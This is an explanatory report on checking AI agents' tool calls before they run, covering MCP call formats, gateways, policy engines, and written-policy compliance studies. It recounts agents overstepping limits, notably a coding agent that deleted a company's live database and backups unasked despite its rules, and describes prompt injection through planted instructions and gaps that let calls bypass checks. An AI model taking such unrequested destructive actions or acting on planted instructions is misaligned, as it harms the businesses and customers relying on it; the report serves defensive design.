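# Checking AI agents' tool calls before they run, when agent governance is immature

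## What is a tool call, and what does it mean to inspect one?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps and uses tools to act on other systems, for example to query a database, send mail, edit files or start servers in a cloud account. An organisation that gives an agent such access also needs agent governance, meaning the owners, limits, approvals, monitoring and records used to direct the agent. Where that governance is immature, the organisation can build part of it into the system as a check that examines each action the agent requests before it takes effect. Such a check is possible because the model only writes requests, which other software carries out.

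### The agent loop

That other software is the harness. It runs the agent's loop, keeps its session and carries out its tool calls, a tool call being a structured request from the model to run a named tool with given arguments. An ordinary office task is enough to show how this works. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a proposed specification for checking agent actions, starts from an employee who asks an AI assistant to summarise third-quarter sales and email the report to the leadership team. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, documents the loop of its own harness, Claude Code, in five steps, and the sales task would pass through them roughly like this:

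1. The harness sends the model the employee's request, along with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any earlier conversation.
2. The model returns text, one or more tool calls, or both. Here it returns a call to the database tool, with a query for the quarter's sales.
3. The harness runs the query and collects the rows that come back.
4. The harness adds the rows to the conversation and runs the model again. The model now returns a call to the mail tool, with the finished summary as the body of the message. The harness sends the mail and feeds back the confirmation.
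5. The model returns text with no tool call in it, telling the employee that the report has gone out, and the loop ends.

Anthropic counts each pass through the model as a turn, so this task takes three. A request to restructure software can lead to dozens of calls in a row. The documentation for Strands Agents, another agent-building toolkit, describes the same cycle of running the model, executing any tool it requests, and running the model again with the result.

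Between steps 2 and 3, the model has written its request, but nothing has happened yet to the database or to anyone's inbox. Software that runs at this stage can stop the action without the model's cooperation. An enforcement point is a place where such software holds a call until a decision allows, changes or refuses it. It can be inside the harness or further along the route to the tool.

### What a call contains

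Harnesses and tools need a common format. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents find and call tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A tool server sends the harness a list of its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for the arguments, and the model picks from that list. The example below shows roughly how the call that mails the sales report would look under the version of the standard dated 28 July 2026. Its layout follows a sample request in Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless Updates*, with some header lines and metadata left out; the names and the address are invented.

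```
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: send_email

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_email",
    "arguments": {
      "to": "leadership@company.example",
      "subject": "Q3 sales summary",
      "body": "..."
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "report-agent", "version": "1.0"
      }
    }
  }
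}
```

The tool is `send_email`, and the arguments are the recipient, the subject and the body. Ordinary software can read these fields and check them against a rule without interpreting the model's reasoning.

Identity is harder to determine from the call. The `clientInfo` field names the calling program, not the employee it runs for. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) explains that credentials accompany each request separately; the block above omits them. Errico distinguishes four layers of identity: the person the agent acts for, the service account whose credentials it uses, the particular agent and conversation, and the permissions attached to each of these at the time. These layers can be badly mismatched, as in one of Errico's examples, where a calendar integration holds administrator access to a whole workspace.

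MCP tool calls no longer carry a session identifier. Earlier versions let the client and server share one, but the July revision removed it so that any copy of a server can answer any request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to link calls can issue a handle, such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The harness still keeps track of the session. Anthropic's harness, for example, gives each session an identifier and, when it resumes one, restores the files the agent read and the actions it took.

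This matters for any check that has only the request to go on. The mail call above could look the same whether the agent had read a table of quarterly totals beforehand or the entire customer file. Errico's definition of an action makes room for the difference:

*a* = (*t*, *op*, *p*, *id*, *ctx*, *ts*)

Here *t* is the tool, *op* the operation, *p* the parameters, *id* the identity, *ctx* the context accumulated in the session and *ts* the time. The MCP request supplies the tool, operation and parameters, and the credential supplies some of the identity. The context (the original request, earlier actions and the sensitivity of the data already read) has to come from the harness or from a record the check keeps. In Errico's example, an employee has asked for a sales summary for leadership, the agent has queried the customer table, and the pending call would send "Customer Data" to an address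 at an outside partner. An agent may well have permission both to query customers and to send mail, so the problem shows only when someone compares the call with the original request and the earlier query.

### Four activities under one name

"Inspecting" an agent's tool calls can refer to several activities, and they differ in what they can stop.

Logging records a call after the tool has run. Security teams already feed these records into systems that search for suspicious patterns and can trigger a response. Errico objects that this happens too late, because the mail has already been sent and nobody can recall it. Organisations still need the records to reconstruct what happened, so the objection applies only to relying on logging alone.

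Some products screen the text a model writes. Such a filter might catch an insult or a password in the sales report, but it could miss that the report is going to the wrong recipient. Microsoft handles actions and text with different products. Its Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that was in public preview in April 2026, controls what an agent does, while Azure AI Content Safety filters what a model writes.

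Connection control determines who can reach a tool. An MCP server can list different tools for different callers, depending on the permissions attached to their credentials, and companies' API gateways verify callers' identities and limit how often they can send requests. The agent in the example would pass these checks because the employee may use the mail tool, but the checks don't determine whether this message should go to this address.

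This report covers a narrower activity, in which software holds a particular call, with its actual arguments, until a person or a program has decided about it. Microsoft describes the decision as whether this agent may invoke this tool with these arguments at this moment, and says the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no built-in place to make it. Microsoft has an interest in saying so because it has a toolkit that fills the gap, but the MCP specification largely supports the point. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, which is up to whoever writes the client. It also requires servers to validate inputs and implement access controls, but whoever runs the server may have no connection to the company whose agent is calling. The specification doesn't designate a place for that company to apply its own rules.

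The July revision made such a place easier to build by putting the method and the tool name in the header lines at the top of the request, where a gateway (here, a proxy between agents and tool servers) can read them without opening the body. The recipient's address is only in the body unless the tool's author has marked that argument to be copied into a header. A check that reads only the headers would therefore detect that the agent is sending mail, but not to whom.

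### The possible verdicts

Errico lists five verdicts for a held call. Claude Code offers nearly the same set through its hooks, which are places in the harness where an organisation's own code can run before a tool does. Anthropic's documentation lists allow, deny, ask and defer, plus the option of rewriting the call's input. Microsoft's toolkit has three verdicts: allow, deny and require approval. All of these take effect after the model outputs the call and before the tool runs.

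| Verdict | What happens to the held call | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The tool runs with the arguments as written | The tool's result |
| Deny | The tool does not run | A rejection message in place of a result |
| Change the arguments | The tool runs with altered arguments, for instance with an outside address removed | The result of the altered call |
| Ask a person | The call waits for someone with authority to approve or refuse it | A result or a rejection, depending on the answer |
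| Defer | The call stays suspended until further information, a new constraint or a person settles the matter | No result until then |

Deferring a call is similar to asking a person to approve it. Errico reserves deferral for cases where the evidence is too thin or contradictory to support a decision, such as when an agent starts replacing credentials outside the usual maintenance window after an ambiguous request. In practice, many of these cases would probably go to a person too. Errico warns that agents can make hundreds of calls a minute, a pace at which people start approving everything without proper review.

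When several checks examine the same call and disagree, Claude Code applies the strictest verdict. From strictest to least strict, the verdicts are deny, defer, ask and allow.

After a call is denied, the loop continues. Claude receives the rejection as though it were the tool's output and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. In the sales example, it might send a second email to another address or upload the report through some other tool. The check has to catch each new attempt, and refusing a call to one tool does little if an unchecked tool can do the same thing.

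### The reference monitor

One difficulty with relying on instructions to the model, instead of checking its tool calls, is that the model also reads text written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that a model will read, so that the model acts on them as though they came from its user or developer. The attacker may type the instructions in directly or hide them in a document, email, web page or tool result that the agent will process.

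A comment field in the sales database could, for example, contain an instruction to copy the report to an outside address. Errico concludes that designers should treat the model and the code that orchestrates it as potentially compromised, and should place the security boundary where decisions become operations on other systems. A rule about recipients then applies equally whether the address came from the employee, a planted instruction or a mistake by the model. This conclusion weakens the case for checks inside the harness, because the harness is part of the layer Errico distrusts.

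Computer security met a version of this problem half a century ago. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, and any of them might write a program to subvert its controls. These were users with legitimate access, so a barrier around the system was no help. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the idea of a reference monitor, which validates every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. The list can take the form of a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permitted operations such as reading or writing in the cells. Anderson attached three requirements to the mechanism:

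- It must be tamper-proof. If a user can alter it, its verdicts are worthless.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs may bypass it, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, or that the system really does always invoke it.

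Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But to read or write files, the program called on the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the mechanism was not always invoked. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

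In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder restated the always-invoked requirement as the principle of complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority (page reproduced for students in Levchenko 2017, *Principles*). They concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering an earlier verdict, because the authority behind it may have changed. An employee's approval of one email to the leadership team is a poor basis for allowing the next email to somebody else.

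Two more of their principles apply easily to tool-call checks. They wanted protection mechanisms kept simple because people rarely notice a flaw that opens an unwanted path when normal use never tries that path. They also wanted access denied unless explicitly permitted. Suppose the mail check uses a list of approved recipients and someone forgets an entry. A legitimate report bounces, and a colleague complains within the hour. If the check used a list of forbidden recipients instead, a forgotten entry would let a message out and probably nobody would notice.

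The analogy has limits. Anderson's concept assumes the system has positively identified every user at all times, which is a strong assumption when an agent works through a shared service account. The access table also applies to only one reference at a time, so an agent with the right to read customer records and the right to send mail would pass both checks even if it was leaking the records. Errico adds the session context to catch such combinations. By Anderson's standards this addition has a drawback, because a mechanism that weighs a whole history against a user's stated purpose is much harder to test completely than a table of permissions.

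Anderson also held that a system not designed for security from the start had little chance of being made secure by retrofit. A check that a company puts in front of agents already in use is a retrofit. It has an advantage over the Air Force's case because tool calls arrive as structured requests at a narrow interface, where a fairly small piece of software can examine them. This advantage applies only to actions that pass through the interface.

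## Why might written policy fail to govern an agent?

Many organisations already have written AI policies for staff or models to follow. Building software to enforce the same rules makes sense only if the written policy isn't enough. Advocates of enforcement usually argue that it isn't, because governance has fallen behind the use of agents and because a model may not follow written rules. There is evidence for both claims, though much of it comes from companies with a commercial interest.

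### What the surveys measure

Deloitte surveyed 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries, all of them directly involved in their organisations' AI programmes. Only 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents, while 74% expected to be using agents at least moderately by 2027. By mature governance Deloitte means capabilities such as these:

- clear limits on which decisions an agent can make alone and which need a person's approval
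- real-time monitoring that flags unusual behaviour
- audit trails that record the full chain of an agent's actions

An organisation could have a carefully written AI policy and none of these. However, respondents rated their own organisations, and Deloitte sells advice on closing the gap it reports. Deloitte ran the survey in late 2025, according to Help Net Security's *More employees get AI tools, fewer rely on them at work* (2026), so the figure is also becoming dated.

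Shares in newer surveys range from 6% to 36%, partly because the surveys count different things. The table compares Deloitte's result with those of Gartner (2026), EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026*, Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* and Netskope (2026).

| Survey | What an organisation had to report | Share |
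|---|---|---|
| EY | Monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of its agents | 6% |
| Netskope | Governance that enforces security and policy on AI in real time | 7% |
| Deloitte | A mature governance model for agents | 21% |
| Gartner | Governance capabilities for agents already in place | 21% |
| McKinsey | At least level three of four in strategy, governance and agent controls | About 30% |
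| Okta | Automated real-time access controls and continuous monitoring (UK only) | 36% |

EY's 6% figure looks alarming mainly because it counts only respondents with several capabilities at once. Each capability alone is much more common. Of EY's 1,754 respondents, 52% apply live monitoring to most or all of their agents, and 65% can immediately halt an agent or revoke its access. Okta's 36% figure is for the highest-scoring country in its survey. All six companies sell advice or products in this area.

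Self-ratings may also be too generous. IT-Online's *Weak AI governance will lead to business-critical service disruptions* (2026) reports a Gartner survey of 298 leaders of IT infrastructure teams in the US and UK, conducted in June and July 2026. Of these leaders, 70% believed their agents were operating within safe boundaries, although 57% called their governance weak, only 15% had automatic circuit breakers to stop runaway agents, and 95% had seen at least one agent-related incident within a year. The incident figure should be read with caution. EY found an even higher rate, 99%, but counted near misses and wrong actions that someone blocked in time, and did not measure severity.

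The most independent evidence comes from APRA (2026), the regulator of Australia's banks, insurers and pension funds, which has no product to sell. In late 2025 it examined a selected group of the largest firms. Most recognised that existing standards applied to AI risk, but few had put governance into practice, and their identity and access management had not yet adjusted to AI agents. APRA also found many firms relying on policy direction, or on detection after the fact, where it wanted enforceable technical restrictions. That criticism concerned employees using AI tools outside approved controls, so it applies to agents only by analogy. APRA describes much the same gap as the vendors do, though it gives no percentages and its sample provides little evidence about smaller firms.

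### A deleted database

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, had written rules for its coding agent. But on 24 April 2026 the agent deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single call to the cloud provider, Railway. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find records for customers arriving to collect their cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

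The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a separate test set-up, when it ran into a problem with credentials and tried to fix it unasked. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* gives three reasons the mistake did so much damage. The access token the agent used was meant for a limited purpose but carried broad permissions, Railway's interface did not require confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the data.

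Jer Crane, the founder, said that Cursor's standing instructions and his company's own project rules had both failed. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reproduces one rule that the agent later quoted, which prohibits destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user explicitly requests them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the rule, read literally, did not cover what happened. A sensible employee would probably have understood its purpose anyway, and in its own account, which Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes at length, the agent conceded that deleting a volume was far worse than the actions named in the rule.

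That account is weak evidence about why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the cause. The story also relies heavily on Crane's public post, and details vary between reports. Business Today describes the task as routine infrastructure optimisation, while Techzine and the AI Incident Database say the agent was working on a staging task.

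A check on the call could have stopped the deletion by holding any request to delete a storage volume until a person approved it. But the call would have had to pass through an enforcement point, and a gateway in front of the company's approved tools would not have intercepted a request that the agent sent straight to Railway. Somebody would also have had to think of storage volumes in advance. If the company had turned its sentence about git commands into an executable rule, one that software can evaluate without asking the agent, that rule would still have allowed this call.

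Simpler controls would also have helped. A token limited to its intended purpose would have prevented the deletion. Railway already delayed deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours, but deletions made through its API took effect immediately. Tom's Hardware reports that after the incident, Railway extended the delay to API deletions and recovered PocketOS's data.

### The argument for enforcement

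Cases like this one feature in a broader argument, which the research firm Forrester states briefly in *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026*. Forrester argues that quarterly reviews cannot govern autonomous systems, so organisations need policy that runs as code while the agent runs. The full argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Written rules can govern people.
2. A model follows a written rule only with some probability.
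3. Agents act faster than people can review.
4. Some actions cannot be undone.
5. Therefore some rules need enforcement outside the model.

People break written rules too. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at large companies, in which 32% believed that staff were using AI in ways their compliance team would not approve. One manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted to uploading company information to an AI app despite understanding the security implications. Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026) reports that a third of respondents to a survey by the governance vendor OneTrust said employees had used unapproved AI tools.

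Written policy alone doesn't govern people either. Where it works, it works because training, colleagues who notice violations, and the prospect of losing a job back it up. An agent can start its next session with no record of the last reprimand. The premise is better stated as a difference between what backs up a rule for people and what backs it up for agents. Stated that way, it also gives employers a reason to want technical controls on staff, as APRA does.

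The best evidence on how often models follow written policy comes from coding agents, because developers write standing instructions for them in files with names like `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the harness loads at the start of a session. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, turned such instructions into small test programs and ran them on 6,541 commits (saved sets of code changes) that agents had made in 268 real projects. The agents complied more often than not, but compliance varied by agent and by kind of instruction. They followed some instructions consistently and essentially never followed others.

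This complicates the second premise. An average compliance rate suggests that any rule might fail at any time, but many of these rules either worked consistently or didn't work at all. An organisation could in principle find out which of its instructions an agent ignores and enforce only those. However, measured compliance may overstate how much the file achieved, because an agent might have written code that satisfies an instruction even without the file.

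Agents seem least likely to follow rules that tell them to hold back. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on the rules that open-source projects set for AI contributions, and no agent, unaided, obeyed a rule to refuse the work or hand it to a person. The agents often hadn't seen the rule, since they opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. But three of the four still never refused when the prohibition was quoted to them directly. Providing the rules also helped only partly in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), where the best model's compliance rose from 63.8% to 71.2% when the researchers gathered the applicable policies for it.

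*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that agents tended to comply less with a simple instruction as they wrote more code within a session. The length of the configuration file, from 25 to 500 lines, made no detectable difference, so trimming a long policy document may not help much.

A written policy can fail because its rules conflict. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a one-page rules file and later found that two of its rules conflicted on the test tasks. One required a particular safety feature, and the other required the agent to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents kept to the task. The fourth added the feature and failed about a third of the hidden tests. Dhuri also placed a gate in front of a mock service to block forbidden requests. The agents seldom attempted one, with or without the rules file, and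 the gate blocked every attempt. There were too few attempts to tell whether the written rules made any difference, but their rarity shows that an agent able to break a rule won't necessarily try to often.

Human attention limits oversight more than agents' speed does. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to intervene. But an agent waits as long as its harness makes it wait, and an approval prompt would have stopped the deletion for an hour or a weekend. In EY's survey, 62% of respondents said capable human judgment covered most or all of their agents, but only 23% applied it consistently to every agent. Many companies have decided not to review everything. Help Net Security reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers in which, for each of five categories of AI, more than half said their teams' systems could work within set limits without regular human checks,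 or could complete a process without human sign-off.

The volume of tool calls adds to the difficulty. Snowflake's *The Enterprise Guide to MCP Gateways* (2026), citing company earnings calls from August 2026, reports that MCP tool calls at the monitoring company Datadog had risen 22-fold since the last quarter of 2025. Snowflake sells a gateway, and growth from an unstated base doesn't show how many calls need review. If only a few dozen a day do, a small team could read them all, but something would still have to select those calls before they ran, and that would itself be a check on tool calls.

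PocketOS got its data back, so its case is a poor example of an irreversible action. Antipov (2026) reported a worse case for a Russian security news site in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups restored only part of what it destroyed. How reversible a deletion is depends on how the storage is designed. An organisation that can add a delay or an independent backup has less need to block the deletion. Neither measure helps once a customer file has reached a stranger's inbox.

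These premises support enforcement outside the model only for rules where even a rare breach would cause serious harm that is hard to reverse, and where software can detect the breach. For a rule about tone or code style, an agent that complies most of the time may be good enough. Checking each call is one way to enforce a rule outside the model. Others include issuing access tokens with narrower permissions and delaying deletions.

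EY's figures also suggest that ordinary controls often stop agents' mistakes. Among organisations that reported an incorrect action by an agent, 77% of those in the best-controlled 6% had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the rest. The answers are self-reported, the organisations differ in many other ways, and EY says the figures show only correlation.

### Which written rules could software enforce?

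Whether software can recognise a breach depends on how people have written the rule. The most detailed evidence comes from *ActPlane* (2026), in which Zheng, Wu and colleagues mainly present a system that enforces rules in the core of the operating system, but also study 64 popular software projects. They split the projects' instruction files, as they stood on 23 May 2026, into 2,116 statements. They classed 64% of these as policies, meaning that they required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent does. The rest described the project.

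That left 1,361 policies, which the researchers sorted by what a computer would need to observe in order to detect a breach:

- 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style, such as a request to explain changes before making them, and the system has no action to observe.
- 38% required reading the contents of a file.
- 29% required observing one event, such as a command, a file access or a network connection.
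- 16% required a record of several events, because the rule concerned their order or where data had travelled.

A system could observe the policies in the last three groups, which number 1,127, or 83% of the total. This seems promising for enforcement, because most of what these projects require of an agent leaves a trace that software can examine without relying on the model.

Zheng and colleagues then asked whether each of the 1,127 contained enough detail to become a rule as it stood. Only 26.4% did. Another 64.2% referred to something that a reader would have to look up in the project, and 9.4% depended on the task at hand. Some of the paper's own examples show the difference:

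| Written instruction | What the check must observe | What the text leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Never push to main directly." | One command | Nothing |
| "Never modify upstream source code." | One file change | Which files count as upstream |
| "Run the full test suite before committing." | The order of two commands | Which command runs the tests |
| "Do not update dependencies without approval." | One change | Whether anyone has approved it for this task |

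About 22% of all 1,361 policies are both observable and complete. That figure overstates how many could control an agent's actions, because many of them are rules about the text of the code, such as a preference for one keyword over another. A rough calculation from the paper's rounded percentages gives around 80 policies, or 6%, that restrict commands, file access or connections and need no further information. Rules that require a memory of earlier events are the least complete, with 95% depending on context, and 81% of the projects have at least one such rule.

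These numbers support enforcement, since software could observe breaches of most of the rules. But enforcement is difficult because someone or something must first supply the missing facts. Zheng and colleagues propose that the agent supply them, since it already reads the project and the request. Their study was partly designed to justify this arrangement. "Observable" here means observable by the operating system, which can detect a command inside a script, so a check limited to tool calls would catch fewer breaches.

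The study has other limits. AI agents extracted and labelled the statements, and people reviewed a sample of 100. The sample favours recent projects about AI agents. A larger census, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), found at least one rule in 98.2% of projects' instruction sets but classed only 52.6% of the average project's statements as rules. The census put references, such as commands and pointers, in a separate category, which may explain some of the difference.

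Both studies deal with software development, where instructions tend to be concrete. Office policies look harder to convert. *PolicyKG* (2026) extracted 443 rules from the 1,663 sentences of the Asian Institute of Technology's complete policies and procedures. According to the paper, a registrar currently reads a paragraph, decides what it means and configures the enrolment system accordingly. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a compiler that turns written airline and retail policies into checks on tool calls. The compiler found candidate rules in only 6 of the 8 airline sections and 8 of the 12 retail ones, and a clause that nobody encodes has no effect on what the agent may do.

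An organisation may not notice when its formal rules omit part of its written policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that if a policy leaves out a necessary condition, enforcement cannot recover what its author intended. The paper recommends checking that at least one formal rule represents each relevant requirement in the prose, then looking for contradictions and for surprising conditions under which the software would allow an action.

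These checks help, but they can't prove a translation correct. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) favours moving enforcement from the model to a deterministic reference monitor. It gives the natural test of correctness, which is whether the prose and the formal rule lead to the same decision in every situation the system could get into. Nobody can run that test directly, because the prose is ambiguous. A policy might restrict quarterly sales figures to the leadership team. To enforce it on the sales agent's emails, someone has to turn "the leadership team" into a list of addresses and decide whether the chief executive's assistant is on it.

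## How does a gateway or a vendor check a call from outside the agent?

Once the organisation has its list of leadership addresses, it can run the rule on a gateway between the agents and their tool servers. When a software company hosts the agent, the customer usually can't put anything between the agent and those servers, so it depends on the vendor to hold each call while the customer's own software decides whether to allow it.

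### One call through a gateway

The sales email would pass through a full-featured gateway in about eight steps, though products differ in which of them they carry out.

1. The harness connects to the gateway. Somebody has replaced the mail server's address in its settings with the gateway's, which is the only change Errico expects the agent to need.
2. The gateway checks the credential that came with the request and works out who is calling and which roles they hold.
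3. When the harness asks what tools exist, the gateway removes those this caller may not use. It may also scan the remaining descriptions for planted instructions.
4. The model picks `send_email`, and the gateway compares the arguments with the tool's schema. A call with no recipient fails here. A call with the wrong recipient passes, because any address is valid text.
5. The gateway gives the caller's identity, the tool name and the arguments to a policy engine, a program that evaluates rules. One rule limits recipients to the leadership list.
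6. If the verdict is to allow, the gateway forwards the call to the mail server. Otherwise it returns a refusal, and the mail server receives nothing.
7. The mail server's reply comes back through the gateway, which can search it for planted instructions or confidential data before the model reads it.
8. The gateway writes a record of the call, the verdict and the reason.

Microsoft tells administrators of agents in Azure, its cloud service, to confirm that each tool's address is the gateway's and not the original server's before they apply any policies. This first step is easy to get wrong, and a tool that someone misses will keep working with its calls unchecked.

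The check in step 5 is still needed after step 3. According to Model Context Protocol, the July revision of MCP lets harnesses cache the list of tools for a period the server sets, so a tool may stay on the model's list for a while after the organisation withdraws it. If the model calls that tool, the gateway still has to refuse the call.

### What the gateway can and cannot read

A gateway can read the whole call and result, but Errico points out that it doesn't receive the employee's request, the conversation or the model's reasoning unless the harness passes them on. It also can't observe what a tool server does after accepting a call. If a reporting tool emails its output to a list of subscribers, the gateway can examine only the request for a report.

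The recipient rule works without this missing context. So does a rule against what Errico calls forbidden actions, which the organisation always blocks, such as dropping a production database. The gateway needs the context for actions that look dangerous but that the user asked for. In one of Errico's examples, an agent tries to delete database records because the user told it to "clean up my test data". A gateway that never received that instruction can't tell whether the deletion was requested or a mistake, so it has to refuse the deletion or send it to a person.

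Errico suggests three ways for the gateway to learn the purpose of the calls. The harness can send the original request when the session opens, the gateway can infer the purpose from the pattern of calls, or the organisation can connect the gateway to the application that holds the conversation. Errico recommends the first, which is hard to reconcile with Errico's distrust of the harness, since a subverted harness could report a request that the user never made.

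The recommendation has also become outdated since February. In Errico's design, the gateway stores its history of each conversation under a session identifier, but MCP has since dropped both that identifier and the opening exchange between client and server. noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) warns that anyone whose gateway routes calls by the old session header has to rewrite it. To connect a query of the customer table with a later email, a gateway now needs the harness to attach its own identifier to both calls. Without one, the gateway could group calls by user and agent, but it would sometimes confuse two conversations.

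The revision also adds headers, so a gateway no longer has to unpack each message to route it, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). The header may also be enough to enforce a rule that bans a tool outright, provided something confirms that the message body names the same tool.

The revision also changes how a server gets input from the user during a call. The server returns a request for that input, and the client resends the original call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, says in the Model Context Protocol's announcement that this will let its tools confirm with the user before running a query that would delete data. A gateway could presumably use the same exchange to get an employee's approval for an email. This approval would be weaker than one that reaches the gateway by a separate route, because the answer would travel back through the harness.

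### Microsoft's toolkit

The Agent Governance Toolkit includes two components that check MCP calls, and they do different things.

Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* documents the more elaborate one. It runs five checks in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. Applied to the sales email, they look like this:

| Check | When it would stop the email |
|---|---|
| Deny list | The organisation has banned `send_email` for this agent |
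| Allow list | The organisation keeps a list of permitted tools and `send_email` isn't on it |
| Argument patterns | The body contains something shaped like a US Social Security number or a card number |
| Call budget | The agent has used up its allowance of calls |
| Human approval | The tool is marked as sensitive, and a reviewer has refused or hasn't answered |

None of these compares the recipient with what the employee asked for. An organisation could write its own argument pattern to match outside addresses, and that would catch the email to the partner company. But patterns can also match harmless text. One built-in pattern matches any text between two backticks, because command shells run such text as a command. Many people also use backticks to mark code in ordinary writing, so an email that quotes a column name that way would fail the check.

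If the gateway hits an unexpected error during these checks, it fails closed, meaning it refuses the call. Microsoft's reason is that a bug in the gateway should never silently let a dangerous operation through.

A companion scanner examines tool descriptions before the agent uses them. It looks for invisible characters, hidden comments and names that differ by only a letter or two from a tool on another server. It also stores a fingerprint of each approved description so it can report if the tool's author later changes it. The scanner checks for deceptive descriptions rather than dangerous tools, so in Microsoft's opening example it passes a tool honestly described as "Execute arbitrary shell commands". The gateway's rules determine whether anyone may use that tool.

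The second component is a simpler proxy. Microsoft's *MCP Governance Policies* explains that it intercepts only tool calls and passes all other MCP traffic through unchanged, including the list of tools. It comes with four ready-made policies. The strictest allows only tools on an approved list, while the loosest allows everything and is meant for demonstrations. Knowing that a company runs this proxy therefore reveals little about which calls are blocked.

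Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes gaps in the toolkit. The toolkit checks each call separately, so it can miss an agent that reads the customer list and then posts it to a public Slack channel. Its log records what the agent attempted and what the toolkit decided, but not whether the action had the intended effect. The toolkit blocks actions when it hits an error, but it allows every action when no rules are loaded, so a developer who forgets to load them gets a dashboard that shows the agent as governed while nothing is enforced.

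The toolkit is also still changing quickly. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, cites release notes up to version 4.0.0 and advises users to pin the exact version they run and budget for migration even on minor releases. Rubinlake expects the greater cost to come from deciding who owns the rules.

### An open-source proxy

The Linux Foundation's agentgateway is a separate program that runs in front of existing tool servers. DZone's *Securing and Scaling Goose-to-Java Agent Traffic*, a tutorial from September 2026, gives the example of fifty developers who each run the Goose agent on a laptop and share tool servers. Without a gateway, each server in this example accepts any caller, so an intern's agent can read the audit trail as easily as a senior engineer's agent can.

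Each laptop connects to agentgateway, a proxy between the laptop and the tools. The proxy first checks a signed token that identifies the caller. It then checks the caller's roles against a rule for the particular tool, which can give engineers but not interns access to the audit trail. Finally, it sends the call to a separate guardrail server, which rejects tool names that contain known attack strings. The proxy forwards the call only if it passes these checks. The tutorial requires agentgateway 1.4 or later.

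An organisation could easily carry two details of the tutorial's set-up into production by accident. The first configuration, built to test the connections, has no token check and forwards calls from anyone. The original tool server also keeps listening at its old address, so the proxy governs only the agents that use the new one. The sample requests follow the March 2025 version of MCP, including the session header, although the tutorial appeared six weeks after the new revision. Gateways will probably have to handle both versions for some time.

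### A cloud provider's policy service

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells the check as part of its cloud. A customer connects tools to a managed gateway and attaches a policy engine. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the engine evaluates every request through the gateway, using the user's identity and the tool's arguments. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates the full release to 3 March 2026.

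In one example from AWS, a rule allows an agent to process refunds only when the amount is below $500. If the agent asks to refund $800, the engine denies the call because no rule permits it. If a customer writes no rules, the engine denies every call, whereas Microsoft's default is to allow them. In the AWS engine, a rule that forbids a call also overrides any rules that permit it.

AWS also validates each rule against the engine's description of the gateway's tools and their arguments. This should catch a rule about a `recipient` field when the mail tool's field is named `to`, but it can't detect that somebody left the chief executive's assistant off the leadership list.

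To catch such mistakes, the service has a log-only mode, in which the engine evaluates calls and records its verdicts without enforcing them. AWS advises customers to start in this mode so that they don't block legitimate work, and says they can also use it to test a single new rule while the established ones stay in force. A week of these logs would show how many legitimate reports the recipient rule would have stopped. Rules in log-only mode don't block any calls until the team starts enforcing them.

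### Agents that a vendor hosts

All of these gateways assume that the organisation controls the network between the agent and its tools. With a hosted service such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, the customer doesn't control the network, the code or the machine. Errico argues that the vendor must then provide the enforcement point, and compares this with platforms such as browsers, which accept both extensions that add features and content blockers that restrict what pages can do. A vendor that lets customers plug in tools could also let them plug in a check.

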